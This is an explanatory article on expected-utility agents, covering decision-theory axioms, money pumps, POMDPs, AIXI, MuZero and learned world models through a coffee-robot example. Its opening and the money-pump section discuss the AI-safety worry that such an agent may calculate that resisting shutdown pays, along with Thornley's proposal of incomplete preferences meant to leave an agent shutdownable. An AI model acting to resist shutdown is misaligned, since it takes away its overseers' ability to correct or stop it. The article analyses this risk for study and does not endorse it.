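# Expected-utility agents: how they choose actions, and what they do when they foresee being shut down

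## What is an expected-utility agent?

An expected-utility agent chooses the available action with the highest expected utility. An action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible results, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each result is. A result's utility is a number for how highly the agent ranks it. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty in philosophy, economics and statistics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an article on the rivals of expected utility theory, calls expected utility the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, the skill of choosing good means to whatever ends one has.

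In AI safety, the expected-utility agent is the standard model for the worry that a machine might resist being shut down. If the agent foresees people switching it off, it may calculate, as it does for every other choice, that stopping them has a higher expected utility than letting them. A robot that fetches coffee illustrates the calculation.

### The coffee robot

The robot has to bring a cup of coffee from an office kitchen to a desk. Its two possible actions are to take the corridor, which is quick but crowded, and to take the long way round, which is slow but empty. An outcome is a complete way things could turn out after an action, including whatever happens after someone shuts the robot down. Only what happens to the coffee matters here, so there are three outcomes to consider.

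The robot's utility function, written U, gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the robot ranks higher. Hot coffee at the desk has utility 10, lukewarm coffee has 8, and a spill has −20. By the robot's estimate, the corridor leads to hot coffee with probability 0.9 and to a spill with probability 0.1. The long way leads to lukewarm coffee for certain. The expected utility of an action a is then

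$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

where P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the robot takes action a, and the sum runs over all the outcomes. For the two routes:

- EU(corridor) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7
- EU(long way) = 1 × 8 = 8

So the robot takes the long way. The corridor's expected utility of 7 is only for comparing it with other actions; any single trip down it has a utility of either 10 or −20. If the robot put the chance of a spill at 5 per cent, the corridor's expected utility would be 8.5 and the robot would take it. The routes tie when the robot puts the chance at one in fifteen. Two robots with identical utilities can therefore choose differently because they hold different beliefs about the corridor.

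The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* states the calculation's assumptions in its section *One-Off Decisions*: the agent knows what it can do, a probability distribution over outcomes describes the effect of each action, and utilities express the agent's preferences. The calculation also covers only a single step.

Adding the same number to every utility, or multiplying every utility by the same positive number, doesn't change which action the agent chooses. Adding 100 gives the corridor an expected utility of 107 and the long way 108. Multiplying the original utilities by 3 gives 21 and 24. In general, replacing U with cU + d, where c is positive, changes every expected utility EU to c·EU + d, because the probabilities of each action's outcomes sum to 1. The order of the actions therefore stays the same. The zero point and unit of utility are arbitrary,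 like those of a temperature scale, so the minus sign on the spill has no meaning of its own.

The ratio between differences in utility is meaningful. Going from lukewarm coffee to hot raises the robot's utility by 2, and going from lukewarm coffee to a spill lowers it by 28. That ratio of 1 to 14 stays the same under any such change of scale. The corridor is worth the risk only if hot coffee is more than 14 times as likely as a spill, and the robot estimates that it is only nine times as likely.

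An expected-utility agent's choice depends on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order. If the spill had utility 0 instead of −20, it would still be the worst outcome, but the corridor's expected utility would rise to 9 and the robot would take it. *Rational Decisions*, Russell and Song's slides for an AI course at Berkeley, contrasts this with an agent that judges every action by its worst possible result, for which only the order matters.

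Decision theorists today mostly take utility to measure preference, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains. These preferences need not be selfish; the coffee robot's utilities, for example, don't concern the robot itself. Classical utilitarians took utility to measure pleasure. Utility also differs from money, because how much a sum is worth to someone depends on how much they already have. The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli illustrated this in 1738 with a ticket that gives an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. A rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for it, but a pauper could not.

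### Why average at all?

One reason to rank actions by a weighted average is that the top-ranked action almost certainly gives the most utility over many independent repetitions. Over thousands of independent trips down the corridor, the robot's average utility per trip would almost certainly be close to 7, while the long way would give it 8. But many choices come up only once, and repeated choices often affect one another. If a spill shorts the robot's motor, the robot can't make the later trips that the long-run average depends on.

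John von Neumann, a mathematician, and Oskar Morgenstern, an economist, offered a different foundation in 1944. They began with preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. (The corridor is a lottery, and so, trivially, is the long way.) They then imposed four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness. Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
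- Transitivity. If the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
- Continuity. If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, provided the chance of X is high enough, and prefers Y to such a gamble if the chance of X is low enough.
- Independence. If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a lottery with some chance of X to one with the same chance of Y, when the rest of the two lotteries is identical.

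An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function U exists such that, for all lotteries X and Y,

$$X \succsim Y \iff \sum_o P_X(o)\,U(o) \;\ge\; \sum_o P_Y(o)\,U(o)$$

where X ≿ Y means that the agent ranks X at least as high as Y. The function is unique except for the changes of scale described above.

The coffee robot shows roughly why this works. Its best outcome is hot coffee and its worst is a spill. By continuity, the robot is indifferent between lukewarm coffee and some gamble between those two outcomes. For this robot, that gamble has a 14 in 15 chance of hot coffee. By independence, replacing lukewarm coffee with this gamble in any lottery doesn't change the robot's ranking. After enough replacements, every lottery becomes a gamble between hot coffee and a spill, and the robot prefers the one with the larger chance of hot coffee. The corridor gives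 a 0.90 chance of hot coffee, and the long way, after the replacement, gives about 0.93. These chances are utilities on a scale where a spill is 0 and hot coffee is 1.

The theorem starts with the agent's preferences and uses U to summarize them, whereas the robot in the example started with utilities and used them to choose.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, as they are for dice, but the robot isn't given the probability of a spill in the corridor. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage derived the probabilities from preferences as well. Suppose the robot can choose between two bets. The first gives it hot coffee if the corridor floor is wet, the second gives it hot coffee if the lift is broken, and both give it lukewarm coffee otherwise. If it prefers the first bet, then by Savage's definition it considers a wet floor more likely than a broken lift. Savage proved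 that when preferences over such acts satisfy his axioms, exactly one probability function fits all of these comparisons, together with a utility function that is again unique up to scale. The probabilities are the agent's own degrees of belief, and an agent that acts on them is an expected-utility agent even if they are badly wrong.

This required Savage to assume a very large set of imaginary acts. For instance, he assumed that for every outcome there is an act that produces it whatever the state of the world. For the robot, that would include an act that puts hot coffee on the desk even if the building has burned down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection of this kind from Luce and Suppes, and notes that later attempts to fix the problem still require an implausibly large set of acts.

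Decision theorists also disagree about what "the probability of an outcome if the agent takes this action" means. Evidential decision theorists use the ordinary conditional probability, so the action counts as evidence about the world. Causal decision theorists count only what the action would bring about. The two theories recommend different actions in some unusual cases, most famously Newcomb's problem, in which someone has predicted the agent's choice and either put money in a box or left it empty, depending on the prediction. They agree in the coffee example because the robot's choice of route is not evidence about how crowded the corridor already was.

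### Three claims in one phrase

"This agent maximises expected utility" can mean that the agent chooses as it should, that its choices fit a certain description, or that it carries out a certain computation. Writers often establish one of these claims and then rely on another.

The claim that an agent should maximize expected utility is only as strong as the axioms behind it. The textbook section *Preferences and Utility* in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* asks readers to accept the axioms and their consequence, or say which axiom to give up. Some philosophers would give one up. Warren Quinn imagined a man wired to a machine with a dial from 0 to 1,000, who gets 10,000 dollars for each notch he turns it up and can never turn it back. He can't feel the difference between one notch and the next, so he may reasonably prefer every setting to the one before. Yet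 setting 1,000 is agony, and he may just as reasonably prefer 0 to that, in which case his preferences are not transitive. Psychologists have also documented at length that people often depart from expected utility in practice, but this doesn't settle how they ought to choose.

The descriptive claim is that an agent's choices look as if it were maximising some expected utility. Representation theorems such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's establish this kind of claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that several philosophers have objected that an agent that fits the description need not really have those probabilities and utilities, since other descriptions fit the same choices. The description also fits any behaviour if there are no limits on the utilities or on what counts as an outcome. For example, a robot that circles a pillar all day maximises expected utility if circling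 the pillar has utility 1 and everything else has utility 0. Predicting that a machine will resist shutdown therefore requires a claim about what its utilities are like, not just that it has some.

The third claim is that the agent internally represents outcomes, probabilities and utilities, and computes with them. This does not follow from the other two claims. Russell and Song give the example of a program that plays noughts and crosses from a lookup table listing the right move for every position. It plays as well as any maximiser could, but contains no utilities. Conversely, a machine that computes expected utilities crudely may make choices that no single utility function fits.

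AI took up the idea largely in the third form. *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, describes several agent designs, including the utility-based agent. A simple reflex agent follows fixed rules for responding to what it currently perceives. A goal-based agent predicts what its actions would lead to and looks for one that reaches the goal, but a goal only separates satisfactory outcomes from unsatisfactory ones. A utility-based agent uses a model of the world to predict the possible outcomes of each action, and picks the action whose outcomes have the highest utility on average. Russell and Norvig think this design is especially needed when goals conflict, as speed and safety do, or when no available action is certain to reach any of the goals. They add that perfect rationality is usually impractical because it requires too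 much computation. The coffee robot is a utility-based agent by assumption. Experiments are needed to find out whether a language model fits even the looser as-if description.

### Will capable agents come to fit the axioms?

According to a well-known argument, the stipulation is hardly needed, because an agent that violates the axioms will accept a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off. On this argument, capable agents won't keep throwing away things they value, so they will end up choosing as if they maximised expected utility, however people build them.

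*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) illustrates the exploitation with a new professor and a corrupt dean. Contract A is a full professorship at 5,000 dollars, B an associate professorship at 5,500, and C an assistant professorship at 6,000. The professor prefers A to B and B to C for the prestige, but prefers C to A because the difference in pay is large enough to matter. He starts with A. He pays the dean 20 dollars to swap A for C, another 20 to swap C for B, and another 20 to swap B for A. He then has his original contract and 60 dollars less, and the dean can offer the same trades again.

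Gustafsson grants that a professor who foresaw the whole sequence of offers would drop out partway, so he rearranges the offers to make even that professor pay. The dean first offers to let the professor keep A for good for a small fee. If the professor refuses, the dean will offer B, and if he refuses that too, he can choose between C and A. The professor reasons backwards from the last step, where he would take C over A. The middle step is therefore a choice between B and C, and he would take B. That makes the first step a choice between B and A minus the fee. He prefers A to B by more than the fee, so he pays, although he could have kept A for nothing by turning down every offer.

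This is a decent argument against cyclic preferences, but it has trouble justifying completeness. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) examined the theorems that AI safety writers cite for the argument and found none showing that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated choices. The representation theorems contain nothing about exploitation. The one result that links avoiding dominated choices to maximising expected utility, the Complete Class Theorem, assumes complete preferences.

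Completeness requires more of an agent than choosing something when it must. An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways, and completeness allows only the first, which is indifference. An agent indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either one as soon as someone adds a dollar to it. The second is what Thornley calls a preferential gap. An agent choosing between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and still have none when the egg comes with an extra dollar.

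Gaps in an agent's preferences allow it to make trades that lose it money, but do not force it to. Suppose the agent holds the egg. It could swap the egg for the album, then the album for the egg minus a dollar, because it has no preference between the two items in either swap. This is a money pump, and it leaves the agent a dollar poorer. Thornley replies that the agent can prevent the loss with a simple policy of never choosing anything it ranks below an option it has already turned down. Having given up the egg, it will not accept the egg minus a dollar, so it keeps the album. Provided the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades, the policy never makes it act against a preference, and no money pump for completeness works on it. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) formalizes a rule of this kind and proves that agents with incomplete preferences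 can use it to avoid such losses even under uncertainty.

Gustafsson has a longer pump that he thinks the agent can't avoid. It relies on Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still available. Under this principle, once the agent has let the egg go, having turned it down shouldn't affect what it chooses next. Thornley's policy violates the principle, so the dispute is about whether an agent may let its past refusals guide its choices.

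The principle has some appeal as a rule for people, but it is much weaker as a prediction about machines. An agent that remembers what it has refused does no worse by its own standards, and it isn't clear what would lead a developer or a training process to remove that habit. This also weakens the rest of the argument, because Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, and for continuity he claims only something close to a money pump. Money pumps also cause losses only when someone runs them, so a robot with cyclic preferences among corridors loses no money unless someone charges it to switch between them.

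The argument therefore gives some reason to expect capable agents to avoid the cruder inconsistencies, but little reason to expect their preferences to be complete. An agent with incomplete preferences could still be built, and Thornley has proposed building one in the hope that it would let people shut it down.

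## How does the agent choose an action, step by step?

The coffee robot's calculation covered one choice, with every probability given. A working agent has to get those probabilities from what it observes and choose again after every action. So it runs a loop. It observes, updates its beliefs, lists its available actions, predicts their outcomes, scores them, takes the action with the best score, and then observes again.

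```
belief = initial probability for each state of the world
repeat:
    observation = sense()
    belief = update(belief, last_action, observation)
    for each available action a:
        EU[a] = sum over states s and outcomes o of
                belief[s] × P(o | s, a) × U(o)
    last_action = the action with the highest EU
    do(last_action)
```

If b(s) is the agent's probability that the world is in state s, the chosen action is

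$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_s b(s) \sum_o P(o \mid s, a)\,U(o)$$

where "arg max" means the action for which the sum is largest. The only addition to the earlier formula is the average over states, which the agent needs because it can't be sure what state the world is in.

The state that matters to the robot is whether the corridor floor is wet. Suppose the floor is wet on one day in ten, and the robot always spills the coffee on a wet floor and always delivers it hot on a dry one. Cleaners leave a mop bucket by the door on 60 per cent of wet days and 10 per cent of dry days. If the robot sees a bucket, it uses Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, to raise its probability of a wet floor to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.09) = 0.4. The corridor's expected utility drops to −2, and the robot takes the long way. If it sees no bucket, the probability falls to about 0.047,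 the corridor's expected utility rises to about 8.6, and the robot takes the corridor.

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a survey of methods for training agents by reward, splits this loop into two functions. The first computes the agent's new internal state from its old one, its last action and the new observation. The second, called the policy, chooses an action from that state. In an expected-utility agent, the policy is the maximization above.

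### Planning more than one action ahead

Many actions matter mainly for what they make possible later, so the agent needs a way to score a whole course of action. The usual model is a Markov decision process, or MDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define one by four parts:

- S, a set of states of the world
- A, a set of actions
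- T(s, a, s′), the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′
- R(s, a), the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, not on how the world got there. A reward is a number assigned to a single step, and the utility of a complete outcome is the sum of its rewards. This is a special case of a utility function, but a convenient one.

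If the agent's run has no fixed end, that total may be infinite. Discounting avoids this by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its undiscounted value. With γ = 0.9, it counts for almost nothing. Kaelbling and colleagues note that the discounted total also equals the undiscounted total the agent would expect if its run had a 1 − γ chance of ending after every step. A patient agent, meaning one with γ close to 1, therefore plans like one that expects to keep running for a long time.

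A policy is a rule that says which action to take after each possible history of observations. In an MDP the agent always knows the current state, and the state contains everything in the history that bears on the future, so the policy only has to assign an action to each state. (With a fixed end, it also needs to know how many steps remain, since the best last move is often a poor first one.) Let V*(s) be the expected discounted reward from state s onwards under the best policy. It satisfies the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

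$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V^*(s') \Big]$$

The value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted average value of the states that action might lead to. If the agent knows the value of every state it could reach next, it can find the best action by looking one step ahead, without comparing entire futures.

The equation has V* on both sides, so the agent can't compute V* directly from it. One standard method, value iteration, starts with every value at zero and repeatedly applies the right-hand side. After t rounds it has the best values for an agent with t steps left, and these approach V* as t grows. The method stops when no value changes by more than some small ε in a round. According to Kaelbling and colleagues' error bound, the resulting policy falls short of the best one by at most 2εγ/(1 − γ) in any state. For ε = 0.01,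 that is 0.18 when γ is 0.9 but nearly 2 when γ is 0.99, so a more patient agent, with a higher γ, needs a smaller ε to get the same bound.

The robot doesn't know whether the floor is wet, so an MDP doesn't quite fit it. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, adds a set of observations and the probability of each one given the action taken and the state it led to. The agent keeps a belief state, which is a probability for every state of the world, and revises it after each step by

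$$b'(s') \propto O(s',a,o) \sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)$$

Here O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o when action a has led to s′, and ∝ means that the agent rescales the results to sum to 1. The sum on the right is the agent's prediction of the world's state after the action, and multiplying by O corrects that prediction using what the agent observed.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a corridor of four cells. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. Moving east works with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves the agent west, and walls stop it at both ends. The agent starts with a probability of one third for each of cells 1, 2 and 4. After it moves east and doesn't see the goal, these probabilities become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After it moves east again and still doesn't see the goal, they become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The agent is now fairly sure that it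 is at the east end, although it has only observed that it isn't at the goal.

The belief state summarises the whole history, so no further detail of the past would help the agent choose. A POMDP is an MDP whose states are beliefs, and the Bellman equation applies to it unchanged. This formulation doesn't need a separate category for actions that gather information. Reading a sign changes the agent's beliefs and moving changes the world, but most actions do some of both.

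### Working backwards

Suppose the robot can look down the corridor, which lowers its score by 1, before it picks a route. Looking delivers no coffee, so any benefit must come from the choice that follows. To decide whether to look, the robot uses backward induction. It works out what it would do at the last step in every situation it might face then, and uses those answers to choose now.

At the last step, after a look, there are two situations. If the floor is wet, the corridor has utility −20 and the long way 8, so the robot would take the long way. If it is dry, the corridor has 10 and the long way 8, so it would take the corridor. The robot expects a dry floor with probability 0.9, and therefore

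$$EU(\text{look}) = 0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 8 - 1 = 8.8$$

The long way without looking has 8 and the corridor without looking has 7. So the robot looks.

Bellman's principle of optimality explains why this works. As *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016) puts it, whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy must themselves be optimal from the state that results. One can check the answer by treating the whole problem as a single choice among policies, a reformulation described in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014). The robot has six:

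| Policy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Corridor, no look | 7 |
| Long way, no look | 8 |
| Look; corridor if dry, long way if wet | 8.8 |
| Look; long way either way | 7 |
| Look; corridor either way | 6 |
| Look; long way if dry, corridor if wet | 4.2 |

Both methods pick the third policy, but listing every policy soon becomes impractical. With two actions and two possible observations at each step, a five-step problem has 2³¹ policies, about two billion. Backward induction over the same problem scores only 4⁵ = 1,024 possible histories.

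In the table, the third policy has an expected utility of 9.8 before subtracting the utility lost by looking. This is 1.8 more than the best the robot could do without looking, so the information is worth 1.8, and the robot should look if doing so loses less than that. *I Don't Want to Think about it Now* (2011) contains the same calculation for an investor. A stock has utility 3 with probability two thirds and −4 otherwise, while a bond has utility 1 for certain. Without more information, the investor buys the bond. Knowing in advance how the stock will turn out would raise the expected utility to 7/3, so that knowledge is worth 4/3.

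Information has value here only because it might change what the agent does. If the long way had utility −30, the robot would take the corridor wet or dry, and looking would only lower its utility by 1. An expected-utility agent can always ignore what it learns and act as it would have anyway, so free and perfect information can't make it worse off by its own estimate. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) states this result as a lemma. Imperfect information is worth less. If the look gives the wrong answer one time in ten, the expected utility of looking falls from 8.8 to 8.34, which is still better than the long way. Below about 83 per cent accuracy, the long way is better.

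Discounting can also remove the reason to look. If a reward one step later counts for γ times as much, looking has an expected utility of 9.8γ − 1, which is below 8 when γ is less than about 0.92. A robot with a γ that low would take the long way without looking.

The robot's choice depends as much on its prediction of its own later behaviour as on its prediction about the floor. If it expected to go down the corridor whatever it saw, it would assign looking a value of 6 and would not look.

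### AIXI, the loop without limits

So far the agent has started out knowing how its world works, or at least knowing the probabilities. AIXI, a mathematical ideal that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, drops that assumption. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and plans against all of them at once. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its choice in cycle k as

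$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program that could be the environment. U is a universal computer, which can run any program (it is unrelated to the utility function U). The last sum includes only programs that, given AIXI's actions, output exactly the formula's sequence of observations o and rewards r. Part of that sequence has already happened, and AIXI learns by excluding any program whose output doesn't match that part.

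The term 2^(−ℓ(q)) is the weight of a program that is ℓ(q) bits long. A program ten bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times the weight, so AIXI strongly favours simple worlds from the start. The bracket in the middle is the total reward from now until the last cycle, m, and serves as the utility. The alternating maxima and sums on the left carry out backward induction over the remaining cycles. Each sum averages over what the environment might send next, and each maximum represents AIXI's best choice of action in response.

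AIXI is the best possible agent in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward when averaged over all computable environments with these weights (*From AGI to ASI*, 2026). In a particular environment, many agents may beat it. For example, AIXI would have to use its first games of chess to learn what game it is playing, which an agent built for chess already knows.

The weights also depend on the choice of universal computer, and a bad choice can make the agent perform very badly. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a "dogmatic prior", devised by Jan Leike and Hutter, under which the agent strongly believes that it will get zero reward forever if it departs from some arbitrary policy. Such an agent never tries anything else, so it never finds out that it was wrong, even though it is maximizing expected reward by its own probabilities.

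No computer, however fast, can run AIXI. It would have to consider infinitely many programs, and no general method can tell whether a program that has produced nothing so far will eventually produce the right output or run forever. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936.

Hutter described AIXI as limit-computable, a weaker property than computability. It means that a program could keep giving provisional answers that eventually settle on the right one, though nobody could tell when they had settled. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) found that the version with an infinite discounted future is not even limit-computable. One obstacle is that if two actions have exactly equal value, a program can compute both values to more and more decimal places without ever establishing that they are equal. Another is that the usual definition of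 value conditions on the interaction lasting forever.

Leike and Hutter fixed both problems by defining value recursively and accepting an action within a small margin ε of the best, which makes the agent limit-computable. They also proved that AIXI is not computable in Hutter's original setting, which has a fixed last cycle, but left open whether it is limit-computable there.

Crude approximations can run on real computers. Hutter describes one, MC-AIXI-CTW, which replaces the set of all programs with a much smaller class of predictors borrowed from data compression, and the full search with a sampled one. It learned to play noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a version of Pac-Man by trial and error, without being given the rules.

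### How real planners cut the loop short

An agent usually can't plan exactly, even if it has a correct model from the start. Leike and Hutter cite a proof that planning in POMDPs is undecidable, which means no algorithm solves every case. Finite problems such as chess are solvable in principle, but the number of possible futures multiplies with each move.

One remedy is to look only a few steps ahead and add an estimate of the value remaining after that. The Bellman equation justifies this, since a single step would be enough if the estimates were perfect. When they are poor, searching deeper usually helps because the score then depends more on predicted rewards and less on the final estimate.

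Another is to sample futures instead of adding them all up. The robot could simulate the corridor 100 times and average the results. Its estimate would usually be near 7, but about 12 per cent of the time it would see so few spills that the corridor would look better than the long way. With 1,000 simulations this almost never happens. Tree search simulates promising actions often and poor ones only enough to identify them as poor.

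Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) combined these shortcuts in MuZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. MuZero plans with three learned functions. A representation function turns past observations, such as recent board positions, into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and an imagined action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. A prediction function takes a hidden state, estimates its value, and assigns each action a probability that reflects how promising the action looks before any search.

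Before each move, MuZero builds a tree of possible futures by running 800 simulations in board games or 50 in Atari video games. Each simulation has three stages.

1. Selection. Starting from the present, the search repeatedly follows the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

   until it steps off the edge of the tree. Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that action, P is its initial probability, N counts visits, and c is a factor that stays between 1.25 and 1.3 over a search of this size.

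2. Expansion. The dynamics function predicts the reward and hidden state for the new step, and the prediction function estimates the value from there on. The new state joins the tree.

3. Backup. The search adds the rewards along the path to the value estimate at its end, with discounting, and averages the total into Q for every action on the path.

Suppose two actions each have P = 0.5. The search has tried the first 30 times, with an average result of 0.6, and the second twice, with an average of 0.5. The first scores about 0.71 and the second about 1.68, so the search tries the second again. If that simulation returns 0.8, the second action's average rises to 0.6. As visits accumulate, the bonus shrinks and the search's choices depend more on the averages.

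The bonus has a fixed size, so the scale of Q matters, even though the scale of a utility function is supposed to be arbitrary. To avoid this, MuZero rescales Q to run from 0 to 1, using the lowest and highest values found so far in the tree.

After the last simulation, MuZero chooses an action based on how often the search visited each one. In the Atari training games, it chose at random, with each action's probability proportional to N^(1/T), where N is the action's visit count and T is a "temperature" that Schrittwieser and colleagues lowered from 1 to 0.25 over training. If the search visited one action 30 times and the only other action 20 times, MuZero would choose the first with a probability of 60 per cent at T = 1 and about 84 per cent at T = 0.25. MuZero therefore sometimes chooses an action that the search visited less often, which gives it more varied games to learn from.

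This is still the decision loop, with some parts missing. MuZero's dynamics function is deterministic, so each imagined action leads to one next state and the tree contains no sum over chance events. MuZero averages over luck only indirectly, through value estimates fitted to the results of many games. Its hidden states need not correspond to anything in the world, as long as they support good predictions of reward, value and policy. The search also doesn't treat the end of a game specially. It can continue past that point, where the network is trained to keep predicting the same value.

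MuZero matched its predecessor, AlphaZero, at Go, chess and shogi, even though it had to learn the rules that AlphaZero was given. It also beat the previous best program on 42 of 57 Atari games. Extra search helped much more in Go than in Atari. In Go, the trained program kept improving with more search time, up to about ten seconds per move, a hundred times what it had used in training. In Atari, the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations, and MuZero played well even with a single simulation, which amounts to following the initial probabilities without looking ahead. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that by then the policy had absorbed the benefits of search. If so, an agent can learn to act like a planner while doing very little planning when it chooses an action.

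### Planners of 2025 and 2026

Many recent robot planners don't search a tree of actions. They work from camera images, and their actions are continuous movements, so there is no short list of moves to branch on. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied five such systems in *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, most of which use the cross-entropy method. The planner draws a few hundred random action sequences, uses a learned model to predict where each would lead, and scores each one by how close the predicted end state is to an image of the goal. It then shifts its sampling towards the best sequences and draws again, often for 30 rounds. The robot carries out the start of the best sequence, then plans again from what it sees next.

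The score in these planners is usually a distance to a goal, whereas MuZero uses a learned estimate of future reward. They also search over fixed sequences of actions, not over policies that respond to what the agent observes. Murphy calls this open-loop planning and lists as a known problem that it is suboptimal in environments with chance events. In the coffee robot example, "look, then take the corridor" has an expected utility of 6 and "look, then take the long way" has 7, so a planner that compares only fixed sequences takes the long way without looking first, which has 8. Replanning after every step doesn't help, because no fixed sequence that starts with looking scores highest, so the planner never looks.

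Robotics still uses tree search. *WorldPlanner* (2025) applies it to real robots, using one learned model to predict what the camera will see, another to predict reward, and a third to propose a manageable number of movements to branch on. The paper presents this as probably the first demonstration of long multi-step planning on real robots with learned world models.

Li and colleagues tested how much of this search is necessary. On Push-T, a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, a system called INTACT succeeded in 96 per cent of development runs whether it scored 9,000 or 2,400 sequences per decision, though it often chose different actions with the smaller number. The sufficient budget ranged from a thirtieth to four fifths of the full one, depending on the system and the task. INTACT needed the smallest budget on most tasks, probably because it starts from actions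 that a learned policy suggests, much as MuZero does.

Cutting the search sometimes lowered scores, and one system fell from 95 to 89 per cent on Push-T. But on Reacher, where a jointed arm has to reach a target, INTACT's score rose from 85 per cent with the full search to 100 per cent with a thirtieth of it. Comparing more options should never hurt if the agent's predictions are right, but it can hurt if they are wrong, because a longer search has more chances to find a sequence of actions that succeeds only in the model.

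## What must the world model supply, and what follows when it is wrong?

The world model is the part of the agent that gives a probability for each outcome, or next state, of each action. It must do this even for actions the agent rejects, since the agent can't reject an action without predicting its outcomes. If those probabilities are wrong, the agent can follow the procedure correctly and still choose badly.

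The world model must supply the probability of each possible result of an action, not only the most likely result. The most likely result of taking the corridor is hot coffee, with utility 10, and the long way leads to lukewarm coffee, with utility 8. A robot that compared only these two results would take the corridor, ignoring the one-in-ten chance of a spill that makes the long way better.

A best guess is enough in some problems. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes the classic case, in which the next state is a linear function of the present state and action plus normally distributed noise, and costs are quadratic. Suppose a robot arm's cost is the square of its distance from a target. The expected cost of a movement is then the squared distance between the target and the arm's average final position, plus the variance of that position. If the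 variance is the same for every movement, it can't affect which one is best, so the controller can act as if its best estimate were the truth. Engineers call this certainty equivalence. The coffee robot can't do this, because the corridor carries a risk that the long way doesn't.

### Where the probabilities come from

The coffee robot's model has the two parts that a POMDP needs for updating beliefs. The transition model, T, gives the probability of each next state, and the observation model, O, gives the probability of each observation.

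Suppose the robot sees a mop bucket by the corridor door, which puts its probability of a wet floor at 0.4. It comes back half an hour later. In that time a wet floor dries with probability 0.8, and a dry floor becomes wet with probability 0.01. Before looking again, the robot predicts a wet floor with probability 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.086. This time it sees no bucket. The probability of seeing no bucket is 0.4 if the floor is wet and 0.9 if it is dry, so the robot's probability of a wet floor falls to about 0.04. The corridor's expected utility is now 8.8, and the robot takes it.

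A robot whose transition model left out drying would make the same observations as the other robot and also apply Bayes' rule correctly, but it would still start from 0.4 and end at about 0.23. It would calculate an expected utility of 3.1 for the corridor and take the long way.

This robot only has to track whether one floor is wet. A robot with a camera faces far too many possible states to list, so designers approximate its beliefs. As Zhu explains, a Kalman filter represents them as a normal distribution, and a particle filter as a finite set of sample states. Engineers also have to supply the transition probabilities. For simple machines, they record states and actions and fit the model that best predicts each next state. They train learned world models in much the same way, but with neural networks and much more data.

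Dreamer 4, from Google DeepMind, is one of a line of agents that learn a world model and then practise inside it. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained it on 2,541 hours of people playing the video game Minecraft (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025). One network compresses each video frame into a set of numbers. A second network receives the past frames, the player's actions and a noisy version of the next frame, and learns to restore the clean version. To predict a new frame, it starts from pure noise and cleans it up in four passes. Different starting noise can give different frames, so the model produces samples from its probability distribution rather than a list of probabilities.

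Hafner and colleagues then added outputs for actions and rewards and trained the policy on imagined sequences, without letting the agent play the real game. In 1,000 test episodes of an hour each, it found diamonds 0.7 per cent of the time, the first agent to do so from recordings alone. Experienced human players take about 20 minutes on average to find them. The agent made an iron pickaxe, an earlier step, in 29 per cent of episodes. A vision-language model that Hafner and colleagues trained to imitate the players in the recordings made one in 11 per cent.

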